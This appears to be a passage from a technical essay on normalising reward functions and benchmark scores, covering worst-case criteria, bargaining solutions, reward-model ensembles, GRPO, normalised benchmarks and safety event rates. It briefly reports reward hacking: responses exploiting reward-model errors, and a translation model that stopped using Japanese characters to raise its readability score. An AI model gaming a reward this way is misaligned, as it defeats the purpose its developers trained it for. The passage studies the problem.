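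Ecoffet and Lehman connect the problem to Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose a deterministic rule never chooses an action when every theory prefers the same alternative, and adding a new action never changes its choice between two existing ones. Then, by Arrow's theorem, the rule must always follow the same theory.

### One change for the whole set of rewards

The policy with the highest worst-case return over a set of reward functions stays the same when every reward in the set is rescaled and shifted in the same way. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) prove this in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* for tasks with a fixed number of steps T. Replacing every reward r with br + c, where b is positive, changes every return J to bJ + cT. The lowest return over the set changes in the same way, so the same policy still maximizes it.

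Robustness to a set of reward functions is a different problem from robustness to the union of all its rescaled and shifted copies. The union contains copies shifted down by any amount, so every policy's worst case is minus infinity and the criterion can't distinguish between policies. With a finite number of copies, the same policy would still have the best worst case, because the worst case in every copy rises with the original one, but the guaranteed minimum would change.

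If the rewards shift separately, adding even one extra copy can change the choice. Suppose the designer adds a copy of the first reward with every return lowered by 10. A's returns are then 10, 2 and 0, and B's are 6, 5 and −4, so A now has the highest worst-case return instead of B.

The guaranteed minimum can mislead even when the choice of policy is sound. Eysenbach and Levine's main theorem is that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for random behaviour, is equivalent to maximising the worst case over a particular set of reward functions. For a single choice between actions with rewards of 2 and 1, the resulting policy takes the first action 73% of the time and guarantees an expected reward of at least 2.31 across the set. This is more than the maximum of 2 possible under the original reward function, because every function in the set gives each action at least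 as much reward as the original does.

### Dividing each reward by its range or standard deviation

One way to restore invariance is to divide the returns under each reward by their range, so that every reward has the same spread. Suppose a third policy, C, has a return of 0 under both rewards. The returns then have a range of 10 under the first reward and 5 under the second. After division, A scores 1 under the first reward and 0.4 under the second, while B scores 0.6 and 1. B therefore has the higher sum and the smaller maximum regret. Doubling the second reward doubles both its returns and their range, so the scores stay the same.

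This method assumes that the full range of each reward function matters equally. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) illustrates the problem with a woman called Sophie. She has 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose value runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. If she divides each theory's values by their range, lying to a murderer to save her family is as wrong under the first theory as causing ten billion lives of agony is under the second, so she should not lie even if her credence in the first theory falls to 0.000001%.

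Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to equalise the variance by dividing each reward by its standard deviation. This differs greatly from equalising the range when one reward puts most options into two groups. Suppose one reward gives 1 to half of 100 options and 0 to the rest, while another gives 1 to one option, 0 to another and 0.5 to the remaining 98. Both have a range of 1, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.07. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the ranges to 2 and about 14, so a typical gap under the first reward is no longer much larger than one under the second.

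Their argument for variance starts from the idea that equally credible theories should have equal influence. They represent a theory's values for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. A theory that is indifferent between all options has no influence, and its point lies on the diagonal where all the values are equal. They therefore measure a theory's influence by the distance of its point from this diagonal. If this is ordinary straight-line distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's values. Other measures of distance lead to dividing by the range, or by the average distance from the median.

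One objection to dividing each reward by its standard deviation is that some rewards have more at stake than others. The division can make a reward for neat formatting count as much as a reward for avoiding injuries. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories actually compare. They argue that it is still useful if no true comparison exists, or if a decision-maker wants to prevent an extreme theory from dominating.

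Both of these normalisers depend on which policies are available, as the best-minus-worst normaliser for regret does. Suppose we add a fourth policy, D, with returns of 0 and −20. The second reward's range grows from 5 to 25 and its standard deviation from about 2.1 to 9.8, while the first reward's range and standard deviation hardly change. With either normaliser, the sum now favours A, even though nobody would choose D.

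Normalising separately in each decision can produce cycles. Suppose three equally credible rewards rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. In a choice between two options, normalising makes the gap equally large under every reward, so the option that most of the rewards favour wins. The designer would therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid these cycles by normalising across all the decisions someone might face, weighted by their prior probabilities, but they concede that this is much harder to apply.

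In reinforcement learning, Ecoffet and Lehman divide each theory's expected returns by their typical spread across actions, averaged over the states the agent visits. Those states depend on the agent's policy, so the policy affects the scaling used to choose it. Their alternative gives each theory an equal budget of votes to use over time. The scale of a theory's rewards then has no effect, but a theory with little at stake can use as many votes as one with a lot at stake.

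### The Nash product

Bargaining theory offers a criterion that needs no common unit. It starts from a disagreement point, which is the pair of returns d₁ and d₂ that the parties would get if they failed to agree. It then selects the policy with the largest Nash product,

[J₁(π) − d₁] × [J₂(π) − d₂].

The Nash bargaining criterion ranks policies by the product of their gains over a disagreement point under two reward functions. Adding a constant to one reward does not change these gains, provided the disagreement point shifts by the same amount. Multiplying one reward by a positive constant multiplies every policy's product by that constant, so the ranking stays the same. The criterion considers only policies that improve on the disagreement point under both rewards, because two losses would also have a positive product.

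Suppose present practice continues if the parties disagree, and its returns are 4 and 1. The product of the gains over present practice is 6 × 1 = 6 for A and 2 × 4 = 8 for B, so B wins. Adding policy D doesn't affect this comparison, but changing the disagreement point can. If present practice had a return of 0 instead of 1 under the second reward, the products would be 12 and 10, and A would win. Someone who cares about the first reward can therefore gain by making disagreement worse for the other side. If the rewards are rival guesses at one true reward, nobody is bargaining, and the designer has to justify the disagreement point in some other way.

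The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead compares each gain with the largest gain available under that reward. With the disagreement point at 4 and 1, A gets 100% and 25% of the largest gains, while B gets 33% and 100%. Running A about 47% of the time and B otherwise gets 65% of the largest gain under each reward. These shares are invariant to rescaling and shifting, but a new policy that raises the largest possible gain can change the choice.

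*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay on putting different utility functions on a common scale, states that no normalisation that leads to efficient outcomes and doesn't simply follow one utility function is immune to lying. This limit applies to both bargaining solutions, so people may have reason to misreport their preferences if the designer learns the rewards by asking them.

### No worse than the reference policy under every reward

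A designer can avoid comparing rewards altogether by requiring that

J(π) ≥ J(reference)

under every reward considered. This requirement depends only on which return is larger, so each reward can change separately. Adding every rescaled and shifted copy of the rewards to the set wouldn't change which policies pass. By contrast, a limit on the largest regret would then admit only policies that are optimal under every reward, because rescaling can make any positive regret as large as we like.

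The main objection to this requirement is that a policy fails if it does worse than the reference policy under even one reward, however much it gains under the others. If the reference is present practice, with returns of 4 and 3, policy B passes but policy A fails because it loses 1 under the second reward, despite gaining 6 under the first. Adding rewards to the set can reduce the number of policies that pass but never increase it. If the set contains a reward and its negative, a policy passes only if it has the same return as the reference under both. The requirement also gives no way to choose between policies that pass, and it guarantees little if the reference policy is poor.

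Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the same comparison with a worst case. From people's comparisons between runs, they construct a set of rewards that explain the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. They then look for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a reference:

maximise over π the minimum over r of [J(π, r) − J(reference, r)].

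These guarantees need a reference because comparisons reveal only the difference in reward between runs. Subtracting the reference's reward removes the shift from every reward function, even if the shifts differ. The unit of reward comes from the assumed formula for how differences in reward affect people's choices.

If the reference is an available policy, it has a gain of 0 under every reward. The best worst-case gain is then at least 0, so the chosen policy is no worse than the reference under any reward in the set. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the behaviour that generated one side of the comparisons as the reference, since the data are most informative about differences from that behaviour.

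### Ensembles of reward models scored by their minimum

Language-model developers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same preference data. A response may exploit an error in one model, but it is less likely to exploit errors in all of them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the most cautious version of this idea, which gives each response the lowest of its scores across the ensemble.

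Coste and colleagues used an ensemble of five reward models and judged the results with a larger "gold" model. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, picking the best of many responses by the ensemble's minimum score avoided the decline in gold score that often follows heavy optimisation, while picking by the mean did not. They report improvements of up to about 75% over single reward models, but such a percentage is meaningful only relative to a stated zero, such as the untrained policy's score. Their win rate doesn't depend on a zero, and by that measure the minimum beat single models 58% of the time.

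Taking the minimum of several rewards is meaningful only if they share a zero point, and comparison data don't provide one. Suppose A and B are two responses to one prompt, and the two rewards in the first table are scores from two reward models. Adding 10 to all the second model's scores for that prompt changes none of its predictions about people's choices, but the response with the higher minimum score changes from B to A. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that such arbitrary constants make both the minimum and the median meaningless.

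To fix this, they add a small penalty during training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero. If the scores for A and B summed to exactly zero, the first model would give them 2 and −2, and the second would give them −1.5 and 1.5. The minimum would then favour A (−1.5 against −2), however the original scores were shifted. Doubling the second model's scores would still switch the choice to B. This sensitivity to scale matters less when all the models learn from the same choices using the same Bradley–Terry formula, because their scores then have roughly the same unit.

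*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) centres the scores more directly, by subtracting each model's average score for recorded responses to the same prompt before taking the minimum. Zero is then the average score of those recorded responses under each model.

The minimum over an ensemble of reward models can be a poor criterion even when the models share a common zero. Eisenstein and colleagues found it inferior to the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. They also found errors that every reward model in an ensemble shared. Language models trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this problem in theory. If all the reward models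 share a bias, the policy converges to the one that is best for the biased average as the ensemble grows. Taking the worst case over an ensemble therefore covers only the errors on which its members disagree.

### Adding up learned rewards

When reward models measure different qualities, developers usually add up their scores. A very high score on one quality can then make up for a poor score on another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed to transform each score r into

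u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Adding these logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities. If people judge each quality independently, the product is the probability that the response beats the reference on every quality.

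In one of the paper's examples, a response beats the reference 90% of the time on both of two qualities, and another beats it 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw scores have the same sum, but the products of their win rates are 0.81 and about 0.45, so the transformation favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

Subtracting the reference score removes each prompt's arbitrary constant, which would otherwise affect the results of a nonlinear transformation. When Wang and colleagues used zero as the reference for every prompt, training for helpfulness produced worse results than it did with raw scores. Subtracting a reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, since such constants don't affect training with a KL penalty.

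The method still depends on the unit in which scores are measured. Doubling all the scores in the example would raise the factor of 1.8 to about 2.4. The unit reflects how consistently people choose, so score differences are smaller for qualities on which people are less consistent. The reference also acts as an implicit weight. Lowering it for one quality makes most responses count as good on that quality, so training concentrates on the others. Wang and colleagues used a standard refusal, such as "I can't answer that", as the reference for harmlessness. When training for helpfulness alone, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of responses from the original model, but they chose lower levels when training for both qualities. The combined method outperformed the best weighted sums of raw scores. However, its independence assumption may fail, for example when the same detail makes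 an answer both helpful and dangerous.

Later work has concentrated on the scale of each reward in GRPO, which standardises scores within a group of responses. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that adding up raw rewards before standardising lets the reward with the largest variance dominate. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98. Standardising each reward first, as Umer and colleagues also do, makes both correlations 0.71. Ichihara and colleagues prove that the ranking of responses in a group then stays the same even if every reward is separately rescaled and shifted.

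In one experiment, models were trained to translate into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under ordinary GRPO, one model stopped using Japanese characters altogether, which raised its readability score. A separate language model preferred that model's translations to the untrained model's 36% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained with each reward standardised first.

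*What to Edit Next* (2026), which describes a system that suggests further edits to an image, also standardises its five rewards separately before weighting them. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead keeps the sum of raw rewards and changes only the divisor, using the correlations between rewards. This prevents large-scale rewards from dominating the divisor, but changing the unit of one reward can still change which response ranks highest.

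Standardising magnifies small differences in reward that may be only noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that when rewards are noisy and close together, training works better without dividing by the standard deviation.

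## Normalised scores in benchmarks

Most benchmarks average results over many tasks, so they also have to weigh one reward against another. One video game may award thousands of points while another awards a single point per goal, and an average of raw scores would mostly reflect the first game. Researchers therefore convert each task's score to

(agent's score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference),

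where the references are usually the scores of two other agents on the same task. An agent that matches the low reference gets 0, and one that matches the high reference gets 1.

Within a single task, shifting or rescaling the reward does not change this score. The score is a ratio of differences between three returns derived earlier, so the subtractions cancel a shift and the division cancels a rescaling. The candidate closes 75% of the gap between present practice and the best policy, and this percentage is a score of this kind.

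### Five scores and their references

If the references were the worst and best possible policies, the normalised score would be 1 minus the normalised regret. Benchmark designers rarely know either policy, so they use reference scores they can measure.

| Score | Scores 0 | Scores 1 (or 100) | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-normalised Atari score | random play | average human player | November 2026 |
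| D4RL score | random actions | an expert at the task | May 2026 |
| Performance gap recovered | the weak supervisor | a strong model trained on correct labels | November 2025 |
| RE-Bench score | the starting solution | a human-written solution | February 2026 |
| DSRL normalised reward | lowest return on record | highest return on record | November 2026 |

The Atari convention is the oldest of the five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes it as typical for these games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still uses it for Atari 100k, a 26-game version that limits an agent to two to three hours of play per game.

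D4RL is a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from recorded data. *D4RL* (2020) sets a score of 0 at the average return of uniformly random actions over 100 episodes and a score of 100 at the return of an expert for the domain. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives these two returns as −280.18 and 12,135. An agent with a return of 6,000 therefore scores about 50.6.

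Performance gap recovered, or PGR, comes from research on whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger system, as people may one day have to do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers train a small model on correct labels, train a large model on the small model's labels, and train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Then

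PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the small model gets 60% of test questions right, the large model trained on its labels gets 72%, and the copy trained on correct labels gets 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6.

RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven machine-learning research tasks that each take a person several hours. DSRL, a suite for offline reinforcement learning with safety constraints, reports a second number alongside the reward.

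### Reward beside cost

The second number is the agent's cost relative to its limit. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DSRL, defines it as

(C + ε)/(κ + ε),

where C is the agent's total cost over an episode, κ is the cost limit, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero when the limit is 0. The formula has no low reference because cost in DSRL is never negative and has a natural zero. Measuring cost in a unit half as large doubles both C and κ, so the ratio stays the same, apart from the effect of ε.

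Researchers treat an agent as safe if its normalised cost is at most 1, and *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) highlights the safe agent with the highest reward. The constant ε doesn't affect which agents count as safe, because the normalised cost is at most 1 exactly when the cost C is at most the limit κ. But it can change how large a violation appears. With a limit of 0, a cost of 1 gives a normalised cost of 11 if ε is 0.1 and 101 if ε is 0.01.

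Averaging normalised costs can hide a violation. *FAWAC* (2024) reports the average over cost limits of 10, 20 and 40. An agent that ignores the limit and always incurs a cost of 15 has normalised costs of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Their average is 0.875, which looks safe because it is below 1, but the agent exceeds the strictest limit by 50%. Averaging over tasks has the same effect, since normalised costs of 0.2 and 1.6 average 0.9.

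Normalised reward scores also depend on how the reference returns are chosen. DSRL fixes the highest and lowest returns once for each task because researchers filter the datasets to vary their difficulty. One comparison in the FAWAC paper, for example, left out a random 90% of the runs whose cost lay between 0 and 30. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) instead defines the references as the highest and lowest returns in the dataset. Under that definition, if a dataset's returns run from 0 to 1,000, an agent with a return of 600 scores 0.6. Filtering out every run with a return above 800 raises the same agent's score to 0.75.

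### References act as weights

Suppose two agents, X and Y, attempt two tasks, and the low reference is 0 on both. The table shows each agent's average normalised score under two choices of high reference.

| Agent | Raw score, task 1 | Raw score, task 2 | Average with high references 100 and 10 | Average with high references 100 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 10 | **0.75** | 0.50 |
| Y | 90 | 5 | 0.70 | **0.575** |

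With high references of 100 and 10, X scores 0.5 and 1 on the two tasks, while Y scores 0.9 and 0.5, so X has the higher average. If the benchmark's designers find an expert who scores 20 on the second task, both agents' scores on that task halve, and Y has the higher average. Neither agent has changed, and X is still better at the second task and worse at the first.

Y leads by 40 points on task 1, and X leads by 5 points on task 2. If the low references are 0 and the high references are h₁ and h₂, X has the higher average normalised score when 5/h₂ is greater than 40/h₁. If h₁ is 100, X leads only if h₂ is below 12.5. Dividing by the gap between the references gives each task a weight, just as the relative scale of two rewards does in a weighted sum. Each raw point counts for less when the gap is larger.

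D4RL's reference scores weight raw returns very unevenly across tasks. For tasks with a simulated robot hand, *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) lists references of 96.26 and 3,076.83 for twirling a pen and −274.86 and 12,794.13 for hammering a nail. A gain of 1,000 in raw return therefore adds about 34 normalised points on the pen task and about 8 on the hammer task. This could be reasonable, because the raw rewards have different units. But if the hammering expert were half as far above random, every gain in hammering would count twice as much.

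A D4RL score of 60 always means that the agent's average return was 60% of the way from a random policy's to an expert's. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) holds that the score makes results directly comparable across tasks, which is true in this narrow sense. But a 60 in hammering is not necessarily as impressive or useful as a 60 in twirling a pen.

### Noisy, close and outdated references

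The formula divides by the gap between two measured scores, so a small gap magnifies any error. Suppose the weak model in a PGR experiment is truly 79% accurate, the student 79.5% and the strong ceiling 80%, which gives a PGR of 0.5. On a test with 1,000 questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the 1-point gap. If the weak model scores 79.9% and the other two measurements are exact, the PGR is −4.

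The result is worse if noise reverses the order of the references. With measured accuracies of 80% for the weak model, 79% for the student and 79.5% for the ceiling, the PGR is (−1)/(−0.5) = 2, so a student that did worse than both references appears to have recovered 200% of the gap. Researchers should therefore report the three accuracies along with the ratio, and omit the ratio if the gap is no larger than the noise.

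However, a negative PGR can reflect a student that really is worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests image classifiers on pictures that differ from their training data, such as photographs degraded in 19 ways. For 11 of these, the strong student did worse than its weak supervisor. The sign of the PGR shows this clearly as long as the ceiling is well above the weak model's performance.

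PGR can also fall when the student gets better. In the earlier example with accuracies of 60%, 72% and 80%, suppose a better supervisor reaches 70% and the student then reaches 75%. The student improves by 3 points, but PGR drops from 0.6 to 0.5 because the low reference rises by more. Someone choosing between the two supervisors should look at the student's accuracy.

On Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests how well agents generalise, many researchers report scores relative to those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues found that a few games with very high relative scores largely determine the average. They recommend normalising by each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead, which also keeps the results from depending on how well one older algorithm does.

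References can also become outdated. An average human player was a demanding standard for early Atari agents, but some later agents have normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. In an average over 55 games, a score of 50 on one game adds about 0.9, nearly as much as human-level play on all the others. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that inflate the average on Atari 100k in this way. A stronger reference would keep the order of agents within each game but, as with X and Y, could change which agent has the best average.

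### Clipping, medians and interquartile means

Clipping limits the influence of very high scores by counting every score above 1 as 1. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a clipped measure called the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1. Suppose one agent scores 3 and 0.2 on two games and another scores 1 and 0.8. The first has the higher average score, 1.6 against 0.9, but the second has the smaller optimality gap, 0.1 against 0.4, so it is better by this measure.

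Clipping suits safety evaluations in which excellence at one task can't make up for failure at another. It also makes the high reference more important, because the reference then sets both the task's weight and the point beyond which improvement stops counting. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend clipping only where a score of 1 is a sensible target and further gains matter little. Clipping negative scores to 0 is harder to defend, because the 11 cases in which the student did worse than its supervisor would look like cases in which the student learned nothing extra.

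Extreme scores have little effect on the median, but so do most other scores. An agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without affecting its median. The median is also noisy. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k and found that estimating the median reliably takes about 50 to 100 runs, whereas most published results use 3 to 10. For one algorithm, using 5 runs instead of 100 shifted the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of that algorithm's average lead of 0.08 over another.

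"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is much less noisy than the median and less sensitive to outliers than the mean. The ranking of well-known Atari algorithms depends on which measure is used. Recent algorithms do well on the median and the interquartile mean, but some rank lower on the optimality gap, which suggests that they have got worse at games where agents are still below human level.

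All these measures are invariant to rescaling and shifting each task's rewards, because they use only normalised scores, but they still depend on the references. Suppose X and Y attempt a third task, where X scores 0.7 and Y scores 0.6. With the original references, X has a median of 0.7 and Y has a median of 0.6. Raising the high reference on the second task from 10 to 20 changes X's scores to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so its median falls to 0.5. Y's median stays at 0.6, so Y now ranks above X.

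The interquartile mean has a more serious drawback in safety evaluations, where it can hide the worst failures. If an agent scores 1 on 15 tasks and −10 on the other 5, the interquartile mean discards those five failures and comes to 1, while the plain mean is −1.75. Discarding the worst quarter is reasonable when researchers want to know whether a learning algorithm is generally better than another, but it makes very little sense when they want to know how badly it can fail.

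Another measure in the same paper, the probability of improvement, needs no references. It is the chance that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task, so it depends only on which score is higher. For X and Y on the original two tasks, it is 50% whatever the references. Like a win rate, it is the same whether one algorithm is 1% or 100% better than the other on every task.

### The geometric mean

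Computer engineers compared machines by timing each one on a set of programs, dividing each time by a reference machine's time on the same program, and averaging the ratios. The ranking could depend on which machine they chose as the reference. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, recommended using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers.

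For two tasks with scores s₁ and s₂ and references h₁ and h₂, the geometric mean is

√[(s₁/h₁) × (s₂/h₂)] = √(s₁s₂) / √(h₁h₂).

The references appear only in the divisor, which is the same for every agent, so they can't affect the ranking. With high references of 100 and 10, X has a geometric mean of 0.71 and Y has 0.67. These fall to 0.50 and 0.47 with high references of 100 and 20. X is about 5% ahead in both cases.

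The geometric mean works for running times because they form a ratio scale, with a natural zero. It fails when zero is arbitrary. Suppose we add 10 to every raw score on the second task. X now has scores of 50 and 20, with a product of 1,000, and Y has 90 and 15, with a product of 1,350, so Y overtakes X. The geometric mean also fails when scores can be negative, as they can in HalfCheetah.

Subtracting the low reference first removes the effect of a shift. The ranking then depends on the product of each agent's gains over the low references, which is the Nash product with those references as the disagreement point. The high references no longer affect the ranking, but the low ones affect it a great deal. The measure has no sensible value for an agent that does worse than random on some task.

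Even with a natural zero, the geometric mean may not measure what a user cares about. A machine that runs two programs in 1 and 100 seconds has the same geometric mean as one that takes 10 seconds for each, but running both programs once takes 101 seconds on the first machine and 20 on the second.

### RE-Bench and an alert threshold

Normalised scores also appear in decisions about whether an AI model is dangerous. Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench for early warning that a model could automate or greatly speed up AI research. If a model's results reach an alert threshold, the company looks more closely at whether the model actually has that dangerous capability.

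Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports an average human-normalised score of 1.27 on RE-Bench, up from 1.04 for the model's predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Both models did better on average than the human-written solutions, but Google DeepMind placed both below the alert threshold. A score of 1 is therefore only a reference point and doesn't by itself show where danger begins. The card doesn't give the threshold as a number, so readers can't tell how close 1.27 is to it.

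The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) leaves out two of the seven tasks because they require internet access, and allows 16 attempts of two hours each on the other five. On four of these, it uses the best of the 16 results, so a model that scores 0 in fifteen attempts and 1.5 in one would get 1.5. This is fair if users could also run the model 16 times and keep the best result, but the score can't be compared with one from a single attempt. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar effect on Atari 100k, where switching from final scores to a more generous protocol reversed the apparent order of two algorithms.

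Invariance to rescaling and shifting does not determine which measure of performance to normalise, as one RE-Bench task shows. The model has to make a training script run faster. The script originally took 300 seconds, the human reference solution took 94, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got it down to 47. The table shows the normalised score for this result under three different measures.

| Measure | Original script | Human solution | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Normalised score |
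|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per run | 300 | 94 | 47 | 1.23 |
| Natural logarithm of seconds | 5.70 | 4.54 | 3.85 | 1.60 |
| Runs per hour | 12 | 38.3 | 76.6 | 2.46 |

Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human-normalised baseline, which matches the ratio of the two times, 94/47. Rescaling or shifting the measure in any row of the table does not change that row's score. But converting seconds to logarithms or speeds is neither a rescaling nor a shift, so the rows give different scores. In an average over five tasks, replacing 1.23 with 2.46 would add about 0.25, slightly more than the reported gain from 1.04 to 1.27. Anyone setting a threshold on the average therefore has to specify the measure for each task as well as the references.

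### Counting events

Some benchmark scores need no reference scores because they count events. In D4RL's AntMaze tasks, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports how often it succeeds in 100 episodes. Another example is the share of a language model's responses that are harmful. These rates have a natural zero and a fixed unit, and rescaling or shifting a reward function doesn't change them unless the model's behaviour or the definition of harm also changes.

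Much of the content-safety testing that companies publish measures event rates. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) reports that, in automated tests, violations of the safety policies in text responses rose by 1.17 percentage points compared with the previous model. Violations fell by 0.48 points in languages other than English and did not change for prompts with images. The card gives only these differences. If the earlier rate for text was 1%, violations more than doubled, and if it was 20%, they rose by about 6%. Such ratios are meaningful because the rate has a natural zero, but readers need the starting rate to calculate them.

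A rate also depends on which prompts the testers use. Suppose one model gives harmful responses to 1% of ordinary prompts and 20% of prompts designed to provoke harm, and another to 2% and 10%. If a tenth of the test prompts are provocative, the overall rates are 2.9% and 2.8%, and the second model looks slightly safer. If a twentieth are, the rates are 1.95% and 2.4%, and the first looks safer. The mix of prompts affects this comparison as the references affected the one between X and Y. Google DeepMind warns that the new figures aren't directly comparable with those in earlier model cards because it has improved its tests.

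Counts of solved tasks depend on the number of attempts. In its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind gave the model between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges and none of 13 newer ones that simulate a complete attack. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would solve a challenge about 10% of the time with 10 attempts and 87% of the time with 200.

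Severity is the main thing an event rate leaves out. A model that insults 20 users in 1,000 has a harm rate 20 times as high as one that gives a single user in 1,000 working instructions for a weapon. Google DeepMind addresses this by having people review the flagged responses. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the reviewers found that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. This verbal judgement is useful, but readers can't use it to compare two models as they could with two rates. Weighting each response by its severity would produce a single number, but someone would have to decide how many insults are as bad as one set of weapon instructions, a decision that counting events avoids.

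## How to state a safety criterion that survives

Counting harmful events is one of four ways to write a safety criterion that doesn't depend on the reward's zero or unit. A designer can:

- compare the policy with named reference policies ("closes at least 75% of the gap between present practice and the best policy");
- limit the probability of a described event ("at most one delivery in 10,000 injures someone");
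- describe two outcomes and give each a number, which fixes the zero and the unit;
- name a gamble that the policy must be at least as good as.

Reference policies work well if evaluators can run them or have good records of them. The designer has to name a specific version of each, because the meaning of "present practice" changes with every upgrade.

An event limit is hard to test when the event is rare. If an event never happens in n independent test runs, evaluators can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Supporting a limit of one injury in 10,000 deliveries therefore takes about 30,000 deliveries without an injury. The limit also has to suit the scale of use. At that rate, a company that makes a million deliveries a day would injure someone in about 100 of them.

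Health economists fix a scale with two outcomes, giving full health the value 1 and death the value 0. A condition that people consider worse than death gets a negative value. In the four-policy example, suppose a parcel that arrives on time is worth as much as the best policy, 100, and one that arrives an hour late is worth as much as present practice, 60. If the designer assigns these outcomes the values 1 and 0, the candidate's value is (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75 in every version of the reward. A designer with several reward functions can give them a common zero and unit by using the same two outcomes for each. This assumes that the difference between the two outcomes matters equally under every reward.

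### The standard gamble

Researchers can place a health condition on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health) by asking a patient to choose between living with it and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and kills otherwise. They vary p until the patient has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.8, the condition has a value of 0.8. Economists call this procedure the standard gamble, and it uses the same construction as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

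Normalised regret has a similar interpretation. Let ρ be a policy's regret divided by the best return minus the worst. Rearranging this definition gives

J(π) = (1 − ρ)·J(best) + ρ·J(worst).

A policy with normalised regret ρ has the same expected return as a lottery that runs the best policy with probability 1 − ρ and the worst with probability ρ. Anyone whose preferences the reward represents is therefore indifferent between the two. A 10% limit on normalised regret requires the policy to be at least as good as a 90% chance of the best policy and a 10% chance of the worst.

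The bad outcome in the gamble can be any outcome worse than the best policy. Suppose it is a warehouse fire with a return of −900. The candidate's return of 90 equals 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−900), so the candidate is as good as a gamble with a 99% chance of the best policy and a 1% chance of the fire. The table gives the equivalent chance of a fire for each of the four policies.

| Policy | Equivalent chance of the worst of the four policies | Equivalent chance of the fire |
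|---|---|---|
| Best | 0% | 0% |
| Candidate | 10% | 1% |
| Present practice | 40% | 4% |
| Worst of the four | 100% | 10% |

These percentages measure value and aren't forecasts. The candidate may never start a fire, since its regret of 10 could come entirely from late parcels. The 1% would then mean that the late parcels are as bad as a 1% risk of a fire.

If the designer changes the bad outcome, the limit has to change too. With the fire as the bad outcome, a 10% limit admits all four policies, just as it did when a new worst policy widened the range of returns. Wording the criterion as a gamble makes it easier to notice when someone has mistakenly kept the old limit, because few regulators would approve a system described as "no worse than a 10% chance of burning down the warehouse".

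A policy can also be worse than the bad outcome in the criterion. If that outcome is present practice, a policy with a return of −900 has a normalised regret of 2,500%, which is too large to be a probability. We can instead say that present practice is as good as a 4% (1 in 25) chance of that policy and a 96% chance of the best policy.

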